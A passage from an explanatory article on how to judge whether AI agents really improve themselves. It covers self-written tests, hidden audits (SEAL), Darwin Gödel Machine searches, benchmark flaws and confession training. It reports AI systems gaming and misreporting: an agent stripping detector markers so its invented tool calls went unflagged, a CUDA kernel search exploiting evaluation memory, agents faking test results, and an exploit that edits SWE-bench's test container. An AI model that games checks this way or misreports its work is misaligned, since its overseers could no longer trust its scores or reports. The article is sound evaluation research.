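The problems got harder, as intended, but by the third round more than a third of the answers the system treated as correct were wrong. In a separate check graded by Gemini, accuracy fell from 71% to 49% over the same three rounds. When a single model both set and solved the problems, accuracy fell from 63% to 33%. Huang and colleagues suspect a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

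Even so, the training raised a four-billion-parameter model's scores on outside math tests by about 6.5 points over three rounds, but the scores dropped sharply in the fourth.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that many of the questions R-Zero generated had no valid answer because they lacked a condition or contradicted themselves. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero trains only on questions for which the solver's answers show a middling level of agreement. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed this filter in the fifth round were valid, although R-Zero's designers had expected it to remove ambiguous ones. Flawed questions probably pass because they make the solver's answers vary, as difficult questions do.

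The challenger also kept rewording the same questions. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round, but the repetition penalty compared only wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups. After ten rounds, the model scored 11.6 points below its starting level. A version that also checked whether questions were valid and new finished 5.8 points above that level.

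Accuracy does not have to fall as problems get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that learned first from a small set of easy problems with known answers and then moved on to harder ones. Its own answers became more accurate over three rounds. The known answers probably helped, and the problems seem to have come from an existing collection, so the model could not add flawed questions of its own to its training.

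### What would make the rate informative

The shop's owner could get a more useful figure than 83 out of 100. Before the agent starts on a goal, she could record the goal and what would count as achieving it in a file the agent cannot edit. The agent should not set that standard alone, because it could write an easy test. Someone else should rate the goal's difficulty before the outcome is known. Goals the agent later abandons, merges or finds blocked should stay in the denominator, with the reason noted.

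She could then compare results at each level of difficulty. The agent in the earlier example would score about 90% on easy goals and 20% on hard ones whichever mix it chose, so weighting the two levels equally would give 55% for either mix. But an agent that sets 90 easy goals attempts only ten hard ones, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. To find out what the agent can do, she would have to assign more hard goals herself, much as Molinaro and colleagues did with their surprise test. She would also have to check at least a sample of the goals reported as completed, because the success count still relies on the agent's own claims.

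## Self-improvement judged by tests the agent wrote

A growing list of skills doesn't show that an agent has improved. In some systems, the agent writes both a program and the tests used to judge it. A rising test score is then also a self-report, even though ordinary software computes it.

Suppose the shop's owner asks her agent to write a program that decides how much of each product to reorder, and to keep improving it. In each round, the agent reads the program and the latest test results, edits the program and the tests, then runs the tests. If they pass, the new version replaces the old one. The language model behind the agent stays the same, and only the code changes. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) calls this process "heuristic learning" and argues that coding agents have made it practical because they can maintain sets of rules that were too large for people to maintain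 by hand.

Letting the agent write the tests is convenient because the owner can't rewrite a full specification after every edit, and tests are a good way to preserve what the program can already do. Some systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, judge new versions on a benchmark that somebody else wrote, but nobody has written one for the owner's stockroom.

The difficulty is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and threw out unproductive rules. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues developed an algorithm that undid a system's changes to itself if they did not speed up its long-term rewards. Recent work on agents has returned to using an outside evaluator and a way to undo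 changes.

### How the gap opens without cheating

The verifier-deployment gap is the difference between an agent's score on its own tests and its performance on a hidden evaluation. The term comes from *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers look for cases where the agent's own score stays high while its performance on the hidden evaluation is low, falls or fails to recover. They do not subtract one score from the other because the two are often in different units, such as a pass rate and points in a game.

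The gap can arise in several ways without any cheating. The shop's agent might test its program on easier samples, such as socks that sell at the same rate every week, when the shop makes most of its money from Christmas goods. It might use a narrower metric, checking only that nothing runs out, so that a program that overfills the stockroom would pass. The program and the tests might also share a mistaken assumption, such as that suppliers deliver in three days when they actually take ten. The program would then pass every test but leave the shelves empty for a week.

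Reward hacking usually involves a measure that someone else wrote and the agent cannot change. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, for example, examines agents that optimize code against a stand-in that is easier to evaluate than the real goal. In the shop, the agent can change the measure. If a test fails, editing the test may be easier than fixing the program, and the edit may look reasonable.

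Narrow tests can let harmful changes through. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote themselves new rules after failures, and software outside their control replayed the failure along with cases that had previously gone well. The software rejected 383 rules on this evidence, of which 211 (55%) improved the case that had prompted the rule but made another case worse. An agent that tested only the failure it was trying to fix would have kept all 211. The 55% is a share of rejected rules, so the share among all proposed rules is lower.

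### Seven models and five Atari games

Guo and colleagues measured the gap with Atari video games. Each agent maintained a policy (a program that chooses moves in the game) and a file of tests for it. It began with a weak policy and some tests, then edited both for ten rounds. It could see its code, its tests and their results, but not the researchers' evaluation of the policy's real performance.

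That evaluation also changed the game by adding "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of making the new one. The agents could not observe this change. The final score for a run is the average over 30 complete games.

Seven models each played five games with no protection against bad edits, producing 35 final policies. All 35 scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 did worse than a player who presses buttons at random, and none matched the human reference score.

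| Game | Random play | Human player | Best final policy | Policies worse than random | Agents' own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 19.1 | 1 of 7 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −16.2 | 6 of 7 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 310 | 3 of 7 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 110 | 3 of 7 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 1,572 | 2 of 7 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

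The count of 15 policies below random play makes the results look slightly worse than they are. Six of them come from Pong, where they scored −21, the lowest possible result, and random play scores −20.7. Those six are hardly worse than random play, though just as useless. In the other four games, nine of 28 policies scored below random play.

The agents scored their bad policies about as highly as their good ones. Based on the published figures, the 15 policies that did worse than random had an average self-score of 0.93, and the other 20 averaged 0.92. GPT-5.5, for example, gave itself 1.00 on all five games, including Seaquest, where its policy scored zero.

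Guo and colleagues distinguish between failures to discover and failures to retain. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a good policy but still scores high on its own tests. The Pong runs stuck at −21 look like failures of this kind. In a failure to retain, the agent finds a good policy and then loses it in later edits. One unprotected Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%.

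The two failures need different remedies. Keeping the old version when an edit makes things worse can prevent a failure to retain a good policy, but it can't help an agent that never found one. A failure to retain also does more harm in a program already in use. The shop's owner might have a reorder program that works well in March and a worse one in May, after two months of reported improvements.

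### The limit on what the agent's own evidence can settle

Suppose some rule, or gate, decides whether to accept each new version of the program. It sees only what the agent can see, such as test results and logs. It can make two errors:

- It can reject a version that is no worse than the old one. Call the probability of this α.
- It can accept a version that is worse. Call the probability of this β.

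The gate therefore rejects worse versions with probability 1 − β and acceptable ones with probability α. It bases each rejection on the evidence it receives, so the difference between these probabilities cannot be larger than the difference between the evidence for worse versions and the evidence for acceptable ones.

The total variation distance, or TV, measures that difference in the evidence. For any pattern in the evidence, such as "at least one test failed", one can compare how often it occurs with worse versions and with acceptable ones. TV is the largest such difference for any pattern. So

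(1 − β) − α ≤ TV,

and rearranging this gives

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

For example, suppose the gate's only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and they pass for 96% of acceptable versions and 90% of worse ones. TV is then 0.06. A gate that accepts every version that passes and rejects the rest wrongly rejects 4% of the acceptable versions and wrongly accepts 90% of the worse ones. These two error rates add up to 94%. No other rule based on the same evidence can lower the total, so under any such rule at least one of the rates is 47% or higher.

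Suppose a hidden check passes 95% of acceptable versions and 30% of worse ones. A gate that used this check would reject 5% of acceptable versions and accept 30% of worse ones, so its error rates would add up to 35%. If acceptable and worse versions had identical records, as in Zhao and colleagues' all-or-nothing result, the total variation distance (TV) would be zero and the error rates would add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

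The inequality holds for any evidence, whoever produced it, so it doesn't show that an agent's own tests are always weak. It also doesn't show that a hidden check will help, because a badly chosen one might not distinguish the two cases either. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show their remedy is the smallest or the only one that could work.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a different kind of limit, which comes from self-reference. A proposed program's behavior can depend on whether the gate accepts it. With no bounds on the proposals or their evaluation, no gate that always reaches a decision can guarantee that it will accept every improvement and reject every other change. This matters less in practice, because the limit doesn't apply when there is a known, finite list of proposals and a bounded test for each. The gate can then try them all, although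 the guarantee covers only the score on that test.

### SEAL, a hidden comparison with one bit of feedback

Guo and colleagues' remedy is SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent still writes tests and can use them to find bugs, but they no longer decide which version to keep. The shop's owner could set it up by putting aside twenty weeks of old sales records that the agent has never seen. Each round would then go as follows:

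1. The agent submits a new reorder program and new tests.
2. Software outside the agent's control runs the current program and the new one on the hidden weeks and scores both. This is the audit.
3. If the new program's score is not clearly lower, the new program and tests replace the old ones. Otherwise the owner keeps the old program and the old tests.
4. The agent learns only whether the software accepted or rejected its version.

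"Clearly lower" allows for some noise. With a slack of 10% and a current score of 20, the gate would accept any new version that scored at least 18. Because the gate compares each version with the current one rather than the best so far, small losses can add up. Five accepted losses of 10% each would take a score of 20 down to 11.8.

Keeping the audit secret prevents the agent from tailoring its program to the hidden weeks. The agent could optimize for numerical scores, but ten accept-or-reject decisions reveal at most ten bits of information. The audit also uses different cases from the final evaluation so that the researchers can check whether SEAL worked.

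In their fullest experiment, on Breakout, Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with stricter rules for the agent's own tests. One rule allowed only edits that made the tests stricter. Another required the tests to show that the new policy beat a trivial one. A third used rollback, restoring the old policy and tests when a new version failed, but the agent's own tests decided whether it had failed. They also tried SEAL with the audit scores revealed after each rejection. The averages in the table come from their results for six models, with three runs each.

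| Rule for accepting a new version | Average final score | Models that beat their unprotected score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.1 | – |
| Tests may only get stricter | 7.3 | 2 of 6 |
| Must beat a trivial policy | 6.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Rollback on the agent's own tests | 9.6 (five models) | 2 of 5 |
| SEAL with audit scores revealed | 15.4 | 5 of 6 |
| SEAL | 21.5 | 6 of 6 |

The stricter rules failed because they did not test whether the new policy was better than the current one. An agent can add more demanding tests for situations that rarely occur, and beating a trivial policy is easy. For four of the six models, each of the two rules led to a lower score than no protection.

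The case for hiding the audit scores is weaker than the averages suggest. SEAL, which hides them, has an average advantage of about 6 points over the version that reveals them. One model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, accounts for three-fifths of that advantage, and its best and worst SEAL runs were 52 points apart. DeepSeek averaged the same with both versions. The version with revealed scores still gave better results than no protection for every model except Doubao.

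In three other games, SEAL raised the final score in nine of 12 comparisons. DeepSeek's score on Ms. Pac-Man rose from 204 to 1,092, and GPT-5.5's score on Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640. Two comparisons on Pong tied at −21, as would be expected if the agents never found anything worth keeping. One of the nine improvements is doubtful because the paper gives GPT-5.5's unprotected score on Ms. Pac-Man as 779 in one table and 879 in another, and its SEAL score of 801 is higher than only the first.

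### How much of the gain comes from rollback

In the Breakout comparison, the rules did not all get the same number of proposed edits, so some agents may have done better simply because they had more attempts. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, a pilot, with equal numbers of proposals.

| Model | No protection | Rollback on the agent's own tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
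| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average loss from the best score reached | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

SEAL raised the average by 7.7 points, but rollback on the agent's own tests had already raised it by 6.2. The unprotected agents also found good policies, with best scores averaging 14.6, about the same as with rollback, but they then lost nearly half of what they had gained.

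This result fits poorly with the paper's title. If an agent's own tests can prevent most of the loss, either the tests contain some useful information or rejecting changes helps regardless of the test results. A gate that rejected the same number of edits at random would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not include one.

The results also differ between the two experiments. With rollback based on its own tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 in the main experiment and 19.9 in the pilot. In the main experiment, DeepSeek, Doubao and GPT-5.5 did worse with this kind of rollback than with no protection, but in the pilot all four models did better with it. With so few runs, it is still uncertain how much of SEAL's benefit comes from the hidden audit. It could be a fifth, as in the pilot, or nearly all.

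The sticky actions also make the results harder to interpret, because the agents had no way to know that the evaluation would repeat some of their moves. Their tests would probably have overestimated performance even if they had been excellent tests of the ordinary game. A person writing tests without this information might have made the same mistake, but no condition used human-written tests. The setup is realistic, since real programs do meet conditions their programmers did not expect, but it mixes the problem of an agent judging its own work with the problem of an agent not knowing where its program will run. SEAL's audit can use conditions closer to the real ones, in which case part of its advantage comes from better information about the game.

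The audit can also be wrong. In a longer SEAL run, DeepSeek's second accepted policy raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate then rejected all 19 later versions, which prevented larger losses but left the worse of the two accepted policies in place. Lu (2026) argues in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a better score alone is not evidence that a new version will work better in use. To conclude that it will, Lu requires, among other conditions, testing both versions on fresh cases each time and making a separately justified allowance for differences between the test and real use. SEAL tests both versions on the same hidden cases but reuses those cases every round.

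An average score can hide damage even when the tests come from outside. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit a written guide to their own work. The usual rule is to keep any edit that raises the average score on a set of validation tasks. In the worst of 20 settings, edits accepted this way broke 45.6% of the tasks the agent could already solve. *SAGE* instead compared the two versions task by task and accepted an edit only if its wins clearly outnumbered its losses. For example, five wins and three losses look like an improvement, but a result at least that good would occur 36% of the time if each task were a coin toss, compared with 0.4% for eight wins and no losses. Under this rule, edits broke fewer solved tasks in 19 of the 20 settings, and final scores rose by an average of 8.7 points. The rule still reuses its validation tasks, so the risk of accepting an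 edit by luck builds up over many rounds.

Even a check outside the agent's control may measure nothing. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) examined an LLM judge on their company's platform that scored whether a set of training examples was varied enough. The judge was supposed to give a lower score when a few sources dominated the set. In the setting the company used, it returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the examples were, and reported no error. Wang and Qi recommend testing a judge by removing the property it is supposed to measure and seeing whether its score changes.

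Wang and Qi also tested whether rollback restores an agent. When they put back a saved copy of the old instructions, the agent's results returned to normal, apart from the usual variation between runs. When a model instead wrote a new edit to reverse the change, the agent had the same outcome as before on about 82% of tasks, compared with 98% when nothing had changed. So the owner needs to keep a copy of every accepted version. Even a perfect rollback cannot cancel orders that the bad version has already placed. In their experiment, accepted changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks, beyond normal variation, while they were in use.

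### Where self-written tests have helped

No independent replication of the Atari study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest comparison is Weng's earlier work, in which OpenAI's Codex wrote programs for many of the same games. Codex also kept its own regression tests, which check that old abilities still work. Its Pong program won 21 to 0, and its Breakout program reached the maximum score of 864. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.4 on Breakout in the Atari study's unprotected runs.

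The models were similar, but the feedback was very different. Codex could see the real game score and watch replays. At 387 points, its Breakout program was returning the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a loop and was no longer hitting bricks. The program would have passed a test that only checked whether the paddle hit the ball. Codex found the problem from the video and the recent moves, and changed the program to knock the ball off course whenever the score stopped rising.

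In a larger batch of 342 runs, Weng told the agents to simplify the code after every new best score and to roll back the simplification if the real score fell. Weng's instructions also turned off sticky actions (random repeats of a move), which made the games easier to master. One program earned 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge by replaying a fixed route from a single starting point, and it would probably fail with sticky actions on. Weng warns that agents can learn to exploit tests that are too narrow.

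In ordinary bug fixing, self-written tests seem to make little difference. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 attempts at real software issues, using official tests to decide which attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 84% of the issues and solved 74%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2% and solved 72%. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 27 issues it had failed before but failed 27 it had solved. Changing the instructions for three other models reduced the number of solved issues by 5, 9 and 13 out of 500, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

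One reason may be that many of these files do not test much. They contained several times as many lines that print a value for the agent to read as lines that check whether a value is correct. Agents could still run a project's existing tests, so the experiment does not show that testing in general is useless. *REAgent* (2026), by contrast, reports that even imperfect tests written by a model helped it fix substantially more software issues.

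Developers also use model-written tests in training. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model should not write both the code and the tests if it can see the code, because it can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests. The researchers instead trained two models, rewarding one more when its code passed and the other more when its tests exposed a fault. The resulting code-writing models matched or beat models trained on tests written by people. But the method still relied on known correct solutions. The researchers ran each test against one and replaced any wrong expected answer.

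Others try to do without known answers. *ZeroCoder* (2026) describes training one model to write both code and tests, using only the results of running the code against the tests. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) explicitly train a model to check its own code, arguing that rewarding only the final result leaves its checks unreliable.

A different approach is to have an agent write the tests before anyone has attempted the task. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent sees the task and the starting files but no solution, so it cannot fit its tests to a particular program. It gets a list of the evidence the tests can read, and must give a change in the database more weight than an agent's statement that it made the change. The researchers measured agreement with official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their system scored 0.79 on customer-service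 tasks, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary coding harnesses using the same model. It scored 0.47 and 0.55 on two sets of terminal tasks not used during development.

When these tests were wrong, they mostly rejected correct work. In a self-improvement loop, that is usually less harmful than accepting bad work, because it slows progress without replacing a good version with a bad one. The researchers have not yet used the tests to run such a loop, where an agent would have many rounds to find the tests' weaknesses.

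## Self-improvement judged by a fixed benchmark

Suppose the shop's owner takes control of the tests away from her agent and requires it to improve its reorder program against a published benchmark, a set of stock-control problems with software that checks the answers. The agent can no longer raise its score by making the tests easier, and a score of 70% means the same in May as it did in March. The score is also no longer a self-report, because outside software computes it.

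The agent can still optimize against the benchmark. It might write 80 versions of the program and keep the highest-scoring one. That version may well be better, but it may also have been lucky on those problems or produced a wrong answer that the checking software accepts. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so choosing by score favors all of them.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

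*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind, a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a coding benchmark instead. Only the harness around the language model changes.

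Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. Outside software scores the new version, which joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

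The method deliberately keeps weaker versions because a poor version can lead to a good one. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their parents. The original agent could run commands and view or replace whole files. Later versions could edit single lines, make several attempts at a task and use another model to choose the best attempt.

After 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so no version edited itself. The gains in that run tapered off early, which suggests that better versions were also better at making the next change.

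### The version that removed the markers

When its transcript grew long, the agent's model sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as ordinary text, without calling any tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations to fix this problem, scoring each version of the agent from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks.

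The detector relied on special markers that the harness wrote into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the detector flagged the text as an imitated tool call. One version scored 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had tried measures such as deleting invented tool output from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by replacing the markers with a differently formatted record, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model still invented tool use, but the detector could no longer catch it.

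The edit looks like routine tidying, and a comment in the code describes it as a switch to a structured format. The edit doesn't show that the agent meant to evade the detector, but anyone choosing a version by its score would have chosen this one. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when it was visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the code could not solve the problem completely, because the agent could still edit the software that wrote the log.

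### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, whose staff also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, had met a similar problem three months earlier with its AI CUDA Engineer. This system writes kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it does not modify itself, but it searches in much the same way. Language models propose many kernels, software checks each one for correctness and speed, and the system builds on the fastest correct ones.

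*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested its system on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark. It reported kernels at least as fast as the standard PyTorch versions on 186 tasks. The reported median speedup was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250, with speedups of 50 times or more on a few operations. A larger claim drew attention, that speedups were "as high as 10—100x", which the newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted.

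Within days, an outside user who examined the kernels found that some were bogus. According to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana acknowledged that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had sometimes avoided the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a known trick of this kind, in which a kernel that does nothing can pass if the evaluation code reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer.

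Sakana followed up in September 2025 with a stricter benchmark. Its paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, includes kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. A kernel that skips the work will usually beat one that does it well, so a search for the fastest kernel will also find kernels that exploit flaws in the checker. Record speedups therefore deserve the most doubt, while a few cheating kernels would barely change the median speedup.

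The original collection of kernels still needed checking when *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* used it as a comparison on 59 problems in March 2026. The researchers reviewed Sakana's fastest kernel for each problem, and whenever they judged that it had gamed the test, they moved on to the next fastest.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

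A benchmark with weak tests can also pass bad work that exploits nothing. Zhang and colleagues report in the *Veritas* paper that when 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 that survived it. Even so, the tests for 26 of these tasks were still letting incorrect patches pass a year later.

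Those 26 tasks could add at most 5.2 percentage points to a score on all 500, so they can't explain a rise from 20% to 50%. But they are only the defects found so far, and a different flaw affected every task. One exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving anything. The official software ran its tests in a container (a sealed-off copy of a computer system) that the agent's patch could modify, and it accepted whatever result came out. An agent that found this exploit while improving itself would have appeared to solve every task.

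*Veritas* also ran solutions of known quality through the official tests of six benchmarks. It rated DeepSWE's tests the strongest it examined, yet on 36 of 106 tasks they gave full marks to a correct patch with a chunk removed. A data-processing task in another benchmark gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". On 23 airline tasks in tau2-bench, an agent that did nothing got full marks, because the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. Some of the successes that Advani counted in that benchmark may therefore have required no work. The official tests erred mostly towards leniency, unlike the tests that *Veritas* generated.

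### The luckiest of 80 versions

Even flawless tests would overstate the best version's ability. Suppose the owner's agent writes 80 versions of its program, each of which would solve exactly half of all such problems in the long run. Each version attempts 60 independent problems. The standard deviation of a version's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, or about 66%. The agent could therefore report a 16-point improvement even though no version is better than any other.

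| Versions tried | Problems per version | Expected best score when every version's true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50% |
| 10 | 60 | 60% |
| 80 | 60 | 66% |
| 80 | 200 | 59% |
| 80 | 500 | 55% |

The calculation treats every attempt as independent. Real versions of an agent tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so their scores vary less and luck matters less. If some versions really are better, the search will also tend to find them, and the winner's score will reflect both skill and luck.

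Luck cannot account for most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress. If none of its 80 versions had improved on the original 20%, the luckiest would have scored only about 33% on 60 tasks. The researchers also tested the most promising versions on 200 tasks. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it, because the 200 include the 60 tasks used to select those versions. In the shop example, a version that scored a lucky 66% on the first 60 problems and its true 50% on another 140 would average 55%.

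The Polyglot results give a more direct estimate. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the original agent scored 14.2%. Its gain over the original agent fell from 24 points to 16.5. The full benchmark's 225 tasks include those 50, so if the agent again solved 38% of them, it solved only about 29% of the rest, which is still about double the original agent's score. Some of the drop may reflect changes that suited the 50 tasks, since the agent had read its own logs from them, and some may be luck.

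### Rescoring the winner

The remedy is to finish the search, run the chosen version on tasks that played no part in choosing it, and report that score. In the shop example, the winner's expected score would drop from 66% to its true 50%. The fresh tasks can be used only once, because if the owner rescored ten finalists on them and kept the best, she would be selecting for luck again.

Several research groups did some form of this in 2026. The cleanest example is *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026). The researchers used 64 Polyglot tasks or 48 short Python problems to choose a version of the agent, then reported its score on 145 other Polyglot tasks or 100 other Python problems. They ran each search 12 times with each of two models. On average, the chosen version beat the original agent by 4 to 8 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the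 Polyglot score rose from 57.4% to 65.2%. These gains are much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the models and the original agents also differed, so the stricter scoring may explain only part of the difference.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an agent propose 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days. They kept a rewrite only if it improved a hidden grade, which rose from 0.703 to 0.778 over seven accepted rewrites. They then tested the results on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. The final version beat the original on all four, and matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. On two of the four, however, the version from step 47 did better than the final one, so the later rise in the hidden grade did not mean improvement on every benchmark.

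The list of changes in the final version also deserves some skepticism. One was a rule meant to stop the agent from picking a solution with a lucky high score. When the researchers replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, it never changed a choice. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case if a single case failed. This was useful, but it meant that the agent's code was altering its own evaluation. Part of the rise in the hidden grade may have come from this repair, which is another reason the outside benchmarks are better evidence.

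### Whether the gains carry over

A change that merely suited one set of tasks should not help on another. The table shows how agents performed when researchers changed the model or the benchmark after the search. It includes results from *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares its system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

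| System and benchmark used in the search | New setting | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin, SWE-bench | o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin, SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Huxley, Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Mendel, Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
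| Huxley, Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% |
| Mendel, Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 55.0% |

Retesting an agent with a different model rules out lucky runs by the old one, but the tasks still overlap with those that guided the search, so a different benchmark is a stricter test. The Darwin agent that had improved itself on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that had improved itself on Polyglot. Most of the lasting gain on Polyglot therefore seems to come from generally useful changes, such as better editing tools. Less of the gain carried over from Polyglot to SWE-bench, perhaps because most Polyglot tasks involve a single file while SWE-bench fixes often span several. In another experiment, a version that had practiced only on Python tasks also did far better than the original agent in other languages.

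The Huxley results show that a large gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Huxley's agent improved from 50.8% to 77.9% on 60 Polyglot tasks but did slightly worse than the original on SWE-bench Pro. The drop is only a task or two and could be chance, but none of the 27-point gain carried over. Huxley's gains have carried over better when only the model changed. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one Huxley agent scored 70% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 45% for the original agent. Liu and colleagues had an interest in their own system doing best, and they acknowledge that they ran few independent searches.

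Self-improvement against a benchmark doesn't necessarily increase cheating. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on writing kernels, a task not used in the search, and checked whether each kernel's speedup held up in a real training program. The original agent gamed the speed test in 55% of 38 cases, the final version in 32%, and the human-built agent in 39%. With so few cases, the size of the drop is uncertain, and the researchers don't know which changes caused it.

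There is less evidence from practical use. Zhang and colleagues mention in *Veritas* that Google's production systems use scheduling rules found by AlphaEvolve, a program that searches for better code. This is good evidence that a search against a fixed measure can produce something useful, but AlphaEvolve was improving the scheduling rules, not itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did not deploy its agents in real software projects. Srikanth's team says its own agents are hard to interpret and may be awkward to fit into a product.

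It is also uncertain whether a self-improved agent is better at improving agents, as runaway self-improvement would require. Srikanth's team had the step-47 version run three new searches and the human-built agent run three more, all from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

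## Training agents to admit failures

Most jobs people give agents have no benchmark, so the shop's owner may have little evidence of how her agent did beyond its own report. Developers have therefore also tried to make agents' reports more honest. To address o3's false claims of having used tools, OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete tasks set up to be impossible. Later methods try to get agents to admit failures on any task, even when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong.

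### Why an admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial

Suppose an agent's owner asks whether it skipped any tests. A "yes" gives her a reason to reject the work, so an agent trying to get its work accepted has little reason to answer "yes" falsely. A "no" is weaker evidence, because the agent could give that answer whether it ran every test or is hiding a skipped one. Advani's AppWorld results fit this pattern, since the agents' reports of failure were always right and most of their claims of success were wrong.

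If a developer rewarded every admission of failure, true or false, the agent would learn to confess to everything, and its confessions would carry no information. The developer has to reward only accurate admissions, which requires some way to judge whether they are accurate.

### A separate reward for honesty

In the method that OpenAI published in December 2025, the model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one and why, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating still keeps any reward it gained that way.

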